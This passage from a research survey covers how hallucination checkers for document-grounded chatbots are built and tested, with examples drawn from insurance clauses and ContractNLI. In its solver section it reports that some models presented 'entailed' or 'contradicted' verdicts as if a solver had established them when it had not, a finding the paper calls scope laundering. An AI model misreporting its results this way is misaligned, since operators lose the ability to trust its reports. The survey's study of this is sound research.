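Detectors based on internal signals also performed poorly on new data. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly, another set of document-based tasks, when Dubanowska and colleagues chose its settings on Dolly, but 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. They also trained a simple classifier on Llama 2's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model passes between its layers. The classifier scored 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on questions about Wikipedia passages.

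LatentAudit had better results on new data, in an easier test. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the hidden states of the most informative words in an answer to get a vector a. A separate model turns the document into a vector d of the same length. The method then calculates the distance between them:

D = √( (a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d) )

Here Σ describes how the differences normally vary, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one. A large distance suggests an unsupported answer. LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942 on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and added less than a millisecond per answer. GPT-4o reached 0.948 as a judge.

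Yu, Xing and Han also tested Σ from the medical questions on general questions that need two Wikipedia passages. AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.928 when they estimated Σ on the general questions themselves. On the medical questions, AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.902 when they used Σ from the general questions. These results show that the method can carry over to a new subject. However, they created the unsupported cases in both datasets by replacing the documents with contradictory ones, so the test doesn't show whether the method would catch the mistakes a chatbot makes when it has the right document.

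ReDeEP and LatentAudit both need access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. Yu, Xing and Han suggest running a smaller open model over the closed model's answers instead, but they tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of access to trace each part of an answer to the passages that contributed most to it. A trained checker then compares the part with those passages, and a human reviewer could read them too.

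### Dropped exclusions

Marking words and measuring probabilities both seem poorly suited to catching an answer that leaves out an exclusion. The answer "Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days" contains no obviously wrong word to mark. An annotator could mark "Yes" as too strong, but neither RAGTruth nor the 2026 benchmark has a category for missing content, so a detector trained on them is unlikely to flag this answer.

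The probability gap could even favour the answer, because the clause makes "14 days" much more probable. The omission might show only in the probability of the full stop, because a model given the clause should give some probability to a continuation about empty homes. If the full stop's probability were 0.6 without the clause and 0.2 with it, the gap would fall by only 0.1 when averaged over the sentence's 11 words and punctuation marks.

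These limits are inferences from the labels and the formula, since none of the tests above removed an exclusion from an answer. In the closest test, Yu, Xing and Han cut key evidence from the document and left the answer unchanged. LatentAudit distinguished these cases from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 on medical questions and 0.82 to 0.86 on the two-passage questions. But the answers in that test contained details the document lacked, so the results don't show whether LatentAudit would detect an exclusion left out of an answer.

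## What benchmark scores show about checkers

The previous sections drew on many separate tests, whose scores are hard to compare. A benchmark partly solves this by giving every checker the same claims with the same labels. But its scores are only as reliable as those labels, and they depend on which errors the benchmark contains.

### The standings on LLM-AggreFact

Each example in LLM-AggreFact has a source document, a claim and a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators supplied the labels, and checkers are scored without tuning their thresholds to each dataset. The 11 datasets contain 29,320 test claims. The last column below gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy among seven leading systems in November 2026, from figures Hobbs and Hinson collected.

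| Dataset | Source of the claims | Claims | Unsupported | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.0–60.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% | 63.9–76.5% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 71.4–78.6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 72.4–75.3% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 75.0–78.6% |
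| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 1,566 | 76% | 77.0–80.9% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 79.7–83.7% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia | 358 | 69% | 81.9–87.1% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 82.7–89.3% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data | 16,371 | 8% | 87.0–90.5% |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 88.6–91.6% |

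A system's overall score is the plain average of its 11 balanced accuracies, so every dataset counts equally whatever its size. On 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a decision model made by Bespoke Labs. The next four were also decision models: Clef (79.0%), Decider and Jev (78.7% each), and d1-ultra (78.5%). GauntletScore, the three-model system, reached 79.51% in its makers' own test. The 95% interval around that score, 78.5% to 80.5%, is about twice as wide as the gap between first and fifth place, so the order of the top systems is weak evidence of which is best.

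Equal weighting also gives the small datasets a lot of influence. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, and catching one more of them raises a system's overall average by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. That lead comes from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore scores 76.5% and nimble-v4-max 67.6%. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6% and GauntletScore 79.8%.

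Checkers have improved by only about three points since 2024, even though language models improved greatly in that time. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% in 2024, before the benchmark included RAGTruth. Without RAGTruth, nimble-v4-max now averages 78.4% and GauntletScore 78.7%. Some of this gain may not reflect better checking, because the labels are public and models may have seen them in training.

### How many of the missing points are label errors

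The best checkers still score about 20 points below perfect. Wrong labels must account for some of the gap, since a checker loses points for a correct verdict whenever the label is wrong.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for such labels in 14 datasets. Eleven came from LLM-AggreFact, and the other three test scientific claims, claims that need several steps of reasoning, and documents in complex formats. They first removed statements that nearly copied the document and statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. They then drew 1,749 examples from the rest, about half of them supported.

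Inspecting an example took a person about four minutes, so they used language models to pick out the suspicious labels:

1. Four models judged every example and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. LLM judges reviewed the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. The 344 examples with explanations that passed all three reviews went to human annotators.
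3. Two of the researchers examined each of these examples. They called the label wrong if both accepted the model's reasoning and saw nothing debatable. If both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, the mistake was the model's. They called everything else ambiguous.

The reviewers judged that, of the 344 disputed cases, 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). They judged the model wrong in only the remaining 68.

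The most common kind of ambiguity, at 38%, was contextual, as when a claim gives a person's full name but the document gives only part of it. Another 30% came from wording with more than one reasonable meaning. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge. In one of these examples, a model treated "United" and "Red Devils" as names for the football club Manchester United and accepted the claim, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably reject it. Most of the rest involved rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

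These figures give a rough upper limit on checkers' scores. A perfect checker would lose 6.7 points to the wrong labels in this sample. It would score 93% if it agreed with all of the ambiguous labels, about 89% if it agreed with half, and 84% if it agreed with none. If the labels in LLM-AggreFact are equally unreliable, they account for between 7 and 16 of the missing 20 points.

Most of the doubtful labels were "unsupported" labels. In the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, the review reduced unsupported examples from 547 to 414 and raised supported ones from 547 to 569. AggreFact-CNN changed most, from 47 unsupported examples to 21, followed by ExpertQA, from 50 to 29. AggreFact-XSum lost only one of its 50. The two datasets on which leading checkers do worst therefore also seem to have the least reliable labels, and one of them is the dataset that put GauntletScore ahead. Wrong labels may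 also partly explain why GauntletScore's two decision models missed so many unsupported claims when used alone.

However, models chose which labels people would inspect, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The researchers read a model's argument against each label before judging it, and this may have persuaded them to reject some correct labels. Their judgments were also quite uncertain, as the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. But nobody re-examined the other 1,405 examples, so any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remain.

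LLM judges tend to accept claims that are true but absent from the document, which also affects how benchmark labels are reviewed. If an annotator correctly marks such a claim as unsupported, the judges' verdicts will contradict the label, and a reviewer may decide that the label is debatable. That may be fair for news summaries, but the strict label was probably right if the document is an insurance policy.

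### Corrected labels and changed rankings

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the 159 ambiguous examples, with their original labels, into a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form the benchmark ClearFacts. They tested nine checkers on both sets, with no worked examples in the prompts. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. The table shows the five checkers that did best with the original labels.

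| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen (32 billion parameters) | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama (70 billion parameters) | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that label problems can distort rankings. MiniCheck scored slightly higher than o1 with the original labels but clearly lower with the corrected ones.

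The GrayFacts scores suggest that part of this change comes from how the examples were selected. Random guessing would score roughly 50 on a balanced set, but o1 scored 9.4. Ambiguity alone can't push a checker that far below chance, but the selection can. GrayFacts includes only examples where a general language model produced a plausible argument against the label, so verdicts from similar models will usually contradict the label too. MiniCheck's verdicts contradicted fewer of the labels.

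The same selection shaped ClearFacts. Each corrected label moved towards a verdict that a general language model had already given, and the procedure could not find wrong labels that matched the models' verdicts. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to limit this bias, but the ranking still included o1, which comes from the same company as two of them, and R1-Llama, which belongs to the same model family as a third. MiniCheck's fall to fifth place is therefore weak evidence that it is the worse checker, and better evidence that revising the labels can reverse differences of one or two points on these datasets.

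Seo and colleagues also tested 12 general models with nine handwritten examples in the prompt. The examples improved every model except one, and o1 with examples scored highest overall. The researchers suspect that instructions alone can't cover all borderline cases. They point out that earlier papers often compared new checkers only with models given no examples, which makes the new checkers look better than they should. MiniCheck fell furthest behind o1 on the two datasets that need the most complex reasoning, and training a small model on artificial examples of such reasoning narrowed the gap.

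### Natural and artificial errors

Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks by where the errors in them come from, which unit of text is labeled, and which types of error the labels distinguish. All three affect what a score means.

Natural errors are ones a model makes while doing an ordinary task, as in RAGTruth. Artificial errors come from a program, or from a model instructed to create them, as in HaluEval. Some benchmarks fall between the two because they use real mistakes but make them more likely. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text a model needs to answer the question.

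In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) show that detection scores in question answering depend heavily on where the errors come from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each of three datasets. It caught 99% of the invented wrong answers in HaluEval, with almost no false alarms, but only 70% of the natural errors in RAGTruth's questions and 77% of those in TRIVIA+, their new benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't trained on any of the datasets, caught between 82% and 87% on all three. The trained model had presumably learned what HaluEval's invented answers look like, which helps little in detecting a real chatbot's errors.

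Benchmark builders can also choose natural errors that are unusually hard to catch, as FaithBench does by concentrating on cases where earlier checkers disagreed. Suppose two checkers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 18% of cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. On a benchmark made up only of these cases, both would average 50%, no better than guessing. FaithBench is less extreme, but its scores are still a poor guide to how often a checker fails on ordinary summaries. It is more useful for testing whether a new checker succeeds where older ones failed.

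Unlike Seo and colleagues, FaithBench keeps doubtful cases and labels them "questionable", so a researcher can calculate a checker's score with or without them.

### Long documents and noisy labels in TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers from three language models to questions about Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical documents. About 35% of the answers contain errors. To collect enough errors, Chen and colleagues chose questions for which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times the average for RAGTruth's questions, and the longest has 94,000.

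Every checker did worse on the longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000. The trained model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is about two pages, and many insurance policies would be much longer. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was also lower for longer documents, at 77.4% for those of 800 words or more compared with 81.0% for those under 200 words. But the two length groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

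People also found the long texts hard. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six judgments for each sentence and removed the least reliable annotators partway through.

Many companies can't afford that much labelling and test their checkers with cheaper labels. TRIVIA+ includes several sets of noisy labels that imitate these cheaper ones. One set comes from an LLM judge that was right 74.9% of the time. Two others replace 15% of the final labels with those of annotators who disagreed with the majority, and a fourth flips 15% of the labels at random for comparison. The table shows how one checker, an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt, scored against each set.

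| Labels used for the test | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|
| Carefully checked human labels | 0.69 |
| Labels from an LLM judge | 0.93 |
| One or more dissenting annotators | 0.68 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.64 |
| Random flips | 0.61 |

The same checker looked worse than it was when the test labels contained random mistakes, but far better than it was when they contained an LLM judge's mistakes, because the judge and the checker tended to be wrong about the same answers. If an insurer used one language model to label its test answers and a similar one to check them, a mediocre checker could get an excellent score.

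Noisy labels lowered scores less when used for training, where the trained model's F1 fell from 0.66 with clean labels to between 0.63 and 0.64. Worked examples helped less on TRIVIA+ than they did for Seo and colleagues, leaving the LLM judge's F1 at 0.69. This may be because Chen and colleagues chose three examples at random from the judge's own mistakes instead of writing nine by hand.

### The same data in different units

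Benchmark labels can apply to whole answers, single claims or individual words, and researchers have used RAGTruth in all three ways. About 35% of the responses in its test set are flawed, but only 8% of the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact are unsupported, because even a flawed response usually consists mostly of supported statements.

Two checkers scored lower on whole responses than on individual claims. Jev had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% when Liu and colleagues tested it on the whole responses in RAGTruth, but 87.0% on the claims in LLM-AggreFact. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 82.7% and 89.0%. The instructions, and perhaps the model versions, also differed between the tests, so judging whole responses may not account for the entire gap. The lower figures are more relevant to a company that wants to block flawed answers, because its checker will have to judge everything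 in an answer.

What counts as one claim varies even within LLM-AggreFact. In AggreFact-CNN, a "claim" is a summary of several sentences, and a summary with errors usually has only one wrong detail. This is one reason leading systems do badly there, in addition to the doubtful labels. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 of these summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly but one of its decision models, used alone, misjudged. In eight of them, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

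### Leaderboards that use a checker to rank chatbots

LLM-AggreFact, FaithBench and TRIVIA+ test checkers against human labels. Other leaderboards use a checker to rank the language models behind chatbots, as FACTS Grounding does with its LLM judges. These rankings measure how often one checker flags a model's answers as unsupported, though people often quote them as the rate at which the model makes things up.

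Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs one of the best-known benchmarks. It gives each language model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks for a summary that uses only the article. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

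Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, Vectara's rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Vectara launched the current set of articles, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro also had a higher rate (13.6%) than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest rate (3.3%).

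Newer models may really add more to their summaries. But the checker's own errors also affect the rates. If h is the true share of flawed summaries, c the share of these that the checker catches, and f the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose the checker catches 80% of flawed summaries and flags 5% of sound ones. A model with errors in 5% of its summaries would have a reported error rate of 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged summaries would be false alarms. A model that made no errors would still have a reported error rate of 5%.

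The bigger problem is that c and f probably differ between models. If they were the same for every model, the leaderboard would still rank the models in the right order. Paraphrasing alone can lower a trained checker's scores, as Mujahid and colleagues found for AlignScore on legal summaries, and a longer summary contains more statements that the checker might flag. If a second model also made errors in 5% of its summaries but had a style that doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, its reported rate would be 13.5%. The leaderboard would show a gap of almost five percentage points between two equally faithful models. Correcting for this would require c and f for each model's summaries, which Vectara's account of the leaderboard doesn't include.

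A different checker can also change how models rank. Tamber and colleagues built a second leaderboard for Vectara that uses FaithJudge as the checker, partly because of the limits of existing detectors. On that leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower hallucination rate (6.7%) than GPT-4.1 (11.9%), but Vectara's main leaderboard ranks GPT-4.1 ahead. The two leaderboards also use different source texts, so the checkers may not be the only reason for the difference.

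### No separate label for dropped conditions

None of these benchmarks has a separate label for dropped conditions. LLM-AggreFact records only whether a claim is supported, and RAGTruth and FaithBench have no category specifically for missing content. TRIVIA+ labels each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An annotator could give the burst-pipe answer that omits the exclusion any one of several of these labels, or decide that it contains no error.

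Two older summarisation benchmarks in Belikova and Rykov's survey have more detailed categories. FRANK includes errors about the circumstances of an event. TofuEval has a category for errors of tense or modality, which would probably cover a change from "may" to "shall". It also has one for a "nuanced meaning shift", which could cover a lost exclusion along with many other changes. LLM-AggreFact includes TofuEval's claims but reduces these categories to a yes or no.

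A high average therefore doesn't show that a checker catches dropped conditions. Suppose such errors make up 2% of the unsupported claims in every LLM-AggreFact dataset. Missing all of them would reduce the share of unsupported claims a checker catches by at most two percentage points, and its average score by at most one point. About one point separates the first and fifth systems in the November ranking.

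## How conditions and exceptions change what a text supports

Before benchmark builders could label dropped conditions separately, they would have to decide how dropping a condition changes a claim. Simple logic is enough to decide this for a short clause. Full contracts are harder because the wording that limits a promise can be pages away from it, and people disagree about how much a reader may assume.

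### The burst-pipe clause as a logical rule

Consider a customer with a burst pipe. Let R stand for "the customer reported the damage within 14 days", E for "the home had been empty for more than 30 days in a row" and C for "the policy covers the damage". As most customers would read it, the clause contains a promise and a limit:

promise: if R and not E, then C

limit: C only if R and not E

Under the promise, meeting both conditions is enough for cover. Under the limit, there is no cover without both.

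The clause doesn't entail an answer if there is even one counterexample, which is a situation that fits the clause but makes the answer false. According to the no-exclusion answer, anyone who reports within 14 days is covered ("if R, then C"). But under the clause, a customer who reports on day 3 isn't covered if the home had been left empty for 40 days, so the clause doesn't entail this answer.

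The plumber answer adds a condition, P, that the customer used an approved plumber, so it becomes "if R and P and not E, then C". The clause entails this, because anyone who meets all three conditions also meets the two in the clause. The answer is therefore supported when "if" means only that the conditions are enough. But most customers would read it as "only if", which is false for a customer who reported in time and used a local plumber.

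| Answer | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Supported | Supported |
| 30-day answer | Fails for a customer who reports on day 20 | Supported |
| No-exclusion answer | Fails for a home that was empty for 40 days | Supported |
| Plumber answer | Supported | Fails for a customer who used a local plumber |

A checker that treats conditions only as sufficient will wrongly accept the plumber answer, and one that treats them only as necessary will wrongly accept the other two.

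Under US consumer law, too, a literally true statement can be misleading. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission's "net impression" standard, which is based on the overall impression a statement creates. This seems a better standard for a chatbot that answers customers than the most literal meaning of "if".

The no-exclusion answer is hard to classify as contradicted or not found. In strict logic, "if R, then C" and the clause could both be true, provided that nobody ever reports in time from a home that has been empty too long, so the verdict is "not found". The verdict becomes "contradicted" if we assume that such a customer could exist, which is reasonable but not stated in the clause.

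### When the same deletion is harmless

An insurer could also write the clause as a refusal: "We do not cover burst-pipe damage unless you report it within 14 days and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row." Deleting the second condition leaves "We do not cover burst-pipe damage unless you report it within 14 days", which is incomplete but still true, whereas the same deletion made the promise false.

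A statement generally becomes stronger when it applies to more cases and weaker when it applies to fewer. A document that supports the original statement also supports a weaker version, but not necessarily a stronger one. Deleting a condition from a promise extends the promise to more customers, and deleting an "unless" clause from a refusal extends the refusal to more customers.

Deleting a whole exception from a prohibition has the opposite effect. Koreeda and Manning quote a non-disclosure agreement that forbids the recipient from sharing confidential information with anyone "except its employees or partners". Without those words, the ban would also cover sharing with employees and partners, so the shortened version is false. A checker therefore has to work out which cases a deletion adds to the rule, and can't rely on finding a word such as "not".

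Whether a dropped condition matters to a particular customer also depends on the other facts. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision only if the applicant has a job. They trained a model to predict whether changing one piece of evidence could alter a decision, using cases adapted from ContractNLI and another dataset. It was right 68% of the time, more often than six other methods. An insurer's chatbot rarely has information about whether a customer's home has been empty, so it is safer to treat any dropped exclusion as an error.

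### What contracts add

The burst-pipe clause puts everything in one sentence, but most policies don't. These examples are invented:

| Feature | Policy text | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distant exception | Page 2: "We cover burst pipes." Page 9: "We do not cover homes under renovation." | "We cover burst pipes in any home." |
| Defined term | "We cover your family's belongings." Definitions: "Family means relatives who live with you." | "We cover your son's belongings in his own flat." |
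| Cross-reference | "We pay for a hotel, subject to section 12." Section 12: "We pay for up to five nights." | "We pay for a hotel until the repairs are finished." |
| Precedence clause | Booklet: "Report damage within 14 days." Schedule: "Report damage within 7 days. This schedule overrides the booklet." | "You have 14 days to report damage." |
| "May" or "shall" | "We may pay for a hotel." | "We shall pay for a hotel." |

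The answer in the precedence row closely matches a sentence in the policy, so a checker that accepts a claim whenever one passage supports it, as under SummaC's maximum rule, would accept this answer.

Distant conflicts also occur in real documents. Brackin looked for privacy policies that make a broad promise, such as not selling personal information, but describe a conflicting practice several sections later. A panel of three language models confirmed at least one such conflict in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026. No human experts checked these results, so the true rate could be quite different.

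Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, told their annotators that "the company must disclose information to affiliates" supports the claim that the company may do so. If the source uses only "may", it doesn't support a claim that the company "must" or "shall" disclose the information, because permission is not a duty. It doesn't contradict that claim either, since another clause could impose the duty.

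### ContractNLI and negation by exception

The main public test of these problems is ContractNLI, which pairs each of its non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses. In 28% of the pairs, the evidence for the verdict was in separate parts of the agreement, sometimes pages apart.

Many of ContractNLI's hypotheses are deliberately worded cautiously, and seven of the 17 contain the word "some", as in "Receiving Party may create a copy of some Confidential Information in some circumstances." A contract that allows copying only with written consent still supports this hypothesis. ContractNLI tests whether a checker notices exceptions that change a verdict, but this wording makes it a weaker test of whether the checker would catch a chatbot saying that copying is allowed without consent.

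Koreeda and Manning call the main difficulty "negation by exception". The clause quoted above first forbids disclosure to anyone, but its exception supports the hypothesis that the recipient may share some information with some employees. They found such exceptions within a single sentence or list item in 12% of pairs and in a different part of the contract in 7%.

They measured the effect on their own trained checker, a version of BERT. The table leaves out "not found" verdicts and separates pairs with the more common remaining verdict for their hypothesis from pairs with the less common one.

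| Exception | Accuracy, common verdict | Accuracy, less common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None in the same sentence or item | 91% | 77% |
| In the same sentence or item | 92% | 40% |
| None elsewhere in the contract | 98% | 72% |
| Elsewhere in the contract | 90% | 0% |

The checker did well when an exception led to the usual verdict, which it could have learned from other contracts without understanding the exception. It did badly when the contract was unusual. But this test used only 61 contracts. Judging from the reported percentages, the 40% was calculated from at most about nine cases and the 0% from at most about four.

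Defined terms seemed to cause less trouble. A clause that gives access only to the recipient's "Representatives" supports sharing with consultants only if the contract defines that word to include outside advisers. The checker did no worse on contracts with such definitions, but all of those examples had the more common verdict, so it may simply have guessed that verdict.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

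In 2021, Koreeda and Manning's best model was 89.2% accurate, averaged over the hypotheses. Always choosing the most common verdict for each hypothesis gave 67.4%. The model was much worse at identifying contradictions, with an F1 of 0.41.

More recent results come from two 2026 papers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ten models without training them on the task. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on ContractNLI's verdicts. Both papers used the same 123 test contracts but different prompts. The last two columns give the share of contradicted and "not found" hypotheses that each model labelled correctly.

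| Model | Trained on ContractNLI | Accuracy | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | Yes | 89.6% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 83.2% | 61% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 82.4% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 81.8% | 75% | 71% |
| Jev | No | 77.4% | 77% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | No | 74.7% | 76% | 59% |

After training, a small model outperformed much larger ones, mainly because it became better at recognising when a contract doesn't settle a hypothesis. It probably learned how ContractNLI's annotators judged such cases, as well as something about contracts. It was also trained and tested on the same 17 hypotheses, so the result may not carry over to an insurance policy. Nayakanti and colleagues found that a simple rule that used only the hypothesis, without the contract, scored 65.9%.

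A model can reach the correct verdict without giving usable evidence for it. In the same study, GPT-5.2 was 80.8% accurate, but its evidence consisted entirely of exact quotations for only 49% of the hypotheses that the contract supported or contradicted. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was slightly less accurate at 78.6%, but its evidence consisted entirely of exact quotations for 78% of those hypotheses.

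Repeating a question gives little protection against wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues asked each model about one hypothesis per contract 12 times, varying which other hypotheses were visible and which answers they requested. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was correct all 12 times for 24 of 30 contracts. In a follow-up with four models, taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, because many of the wrong answers were the same every time.

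Some published ContractNLI scores come from an easier version of the task. *LegalBench* (2023) uses short excerpts instead of full contracts and two verdicts instead of three. Many of its unsupported examples pair a hypothesis with a random excerpt about something else, so a model can reject them because the topics differ.

Such scores may also overstate how well models cope with difficult drafting. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite cases to make them harder without changing the right answer. Accuracy on ContractNLI fell by an average of 15.6% across three Qwen models. Because the method searches for versions that a model gets wrong, the drop shows that weaknesses exist but not how often they would matter. People checked whether the answers were still correct after rewriting, but not for ContractNLI.

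### What strict logic does to the labels

Wang and colleagues checked how many of ContractNLI's verdicts would still hold under a strict definition of entailment. Their annotators could use only the quoted contract text, not legal knowledge or assumptions about normal business practice.

Relabelling changed 109 labels. Of these, 71 went from entailed to neutral, the paper's term for "not found", and 18 went from contradicted to neutral. Only 18 went from neutral to either of the other two verdicts. The paper gives the number of relabelled examples as 400 in the text, but the totals in its table add up to 500. The table's figures imply that about a third of the hypotheses originally labelled as entailed became neutral.

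In one example, a contract restricts the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis is that the information can't be used for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues call this neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure. In another example, a contract covers information however it is disclosed or recorded. They decided that this doesn't entail the hypothesis that confidential information may include spoken information, because the contract never states that speech is a form of disclosure.

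The second decision seems too strict, and even trained annotators found the distinction hard to make. Two of them agreed on 81% of examples, with a kappa of 0.63 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were between entailed and neutral, and a logician settled them.

### Letting a solver decide

Strict definitions make it possible to hand the final decision to a program. Z3, the solver that Wang and colleagues used, determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To check a claim against a clause, a language model first translates both into formulas. Z3 then answers two questions:

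1. Can the clause be true while the claim is false? If not, the clause entails the claim.
2. Can the clause and the claim both be true? If not, the clause contradicts the claim.

If both are possible, the verdict is neutral. For the no-exclusion answer, answering the first question would produce a counterexample, the customer whose home was empty for 40 days. A reviewer could understand it without reading any formulas.

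Wang and colleagues compared three methods on 610 examples, including new hypotheses they wrote to supply missing assumptions. The first method gave a model the annotation guidelines and asked for a verdict. The second had the model translate the texts into formulas and give the verdict itself, as if it had run the solver. The third used the solver Z3 to determine the verdict. Always choosing the most common verdict would score 48%.

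| Model | Direct prompt | Model's own verdict from formulas | Z3 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but formulas helped only three of the five models, and only Claude improved by a wide margin. Z3 did worse than the direct prompt for every model except Claude.

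Part of the problem was broken code. After three attempts at repair, 24% of DeepSeek's translations still gave no usable result. Leaving those out raises its Z3 accuracy to about 59%, which is below its score with a direct prompt. None of Claude's translations failed this way, so its 74.5% is a better indication of how well the method can work.

Translating the text into formulas also introduced errors. One contract required each party to return all materials on request, but the formulas added permissions and surviving obligations that the contract did not contain. Z3 reasons only from the formulas it receives, so a valid proof can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the contract.

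With the second method, models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as though the formulas established it, when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid code was excluded. An operator who wants a solver's guarantee therefore needs to run the solver.

First-order logic, the formal language Wang and colleagues used, is also an awkward fit for contracts. Z3 can conclude that the burst-pipe clause covers a customer only if its input establishes that the home was not empty. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses a different kind of logic that allows defaults. A program could treat the customer as covered until it receives a fact that triggers the exclusion, which is closer to how insurers write policies.

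One system uses a language model to translate a policy into rules once, another to extract the facts from each query, and a solver to apply the rules to those facts. On airline baggage fees, it was right in 94% to 100% of cases with three of the four models tested. The same models scored at most 38% when they read the policy in a prompt. On income tax, the system scored only 31% with each of the four models. Since the different models all used the same translated rules, gaps in those rules are a likely cause. These tests applied a policy to a person's circumstances and did not check chatbot answers, which would also need to be translated for the solver.

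Similar methods exist for insurance and chatbots. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) used language models to turn sections of a health insurance policy into a rule that is true exactly when the policy covers a claim. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock service uses the translate-and-solve approach in its Automated Reasoning checks.

### Do models assume too much, or is strict logic the wrong standard?

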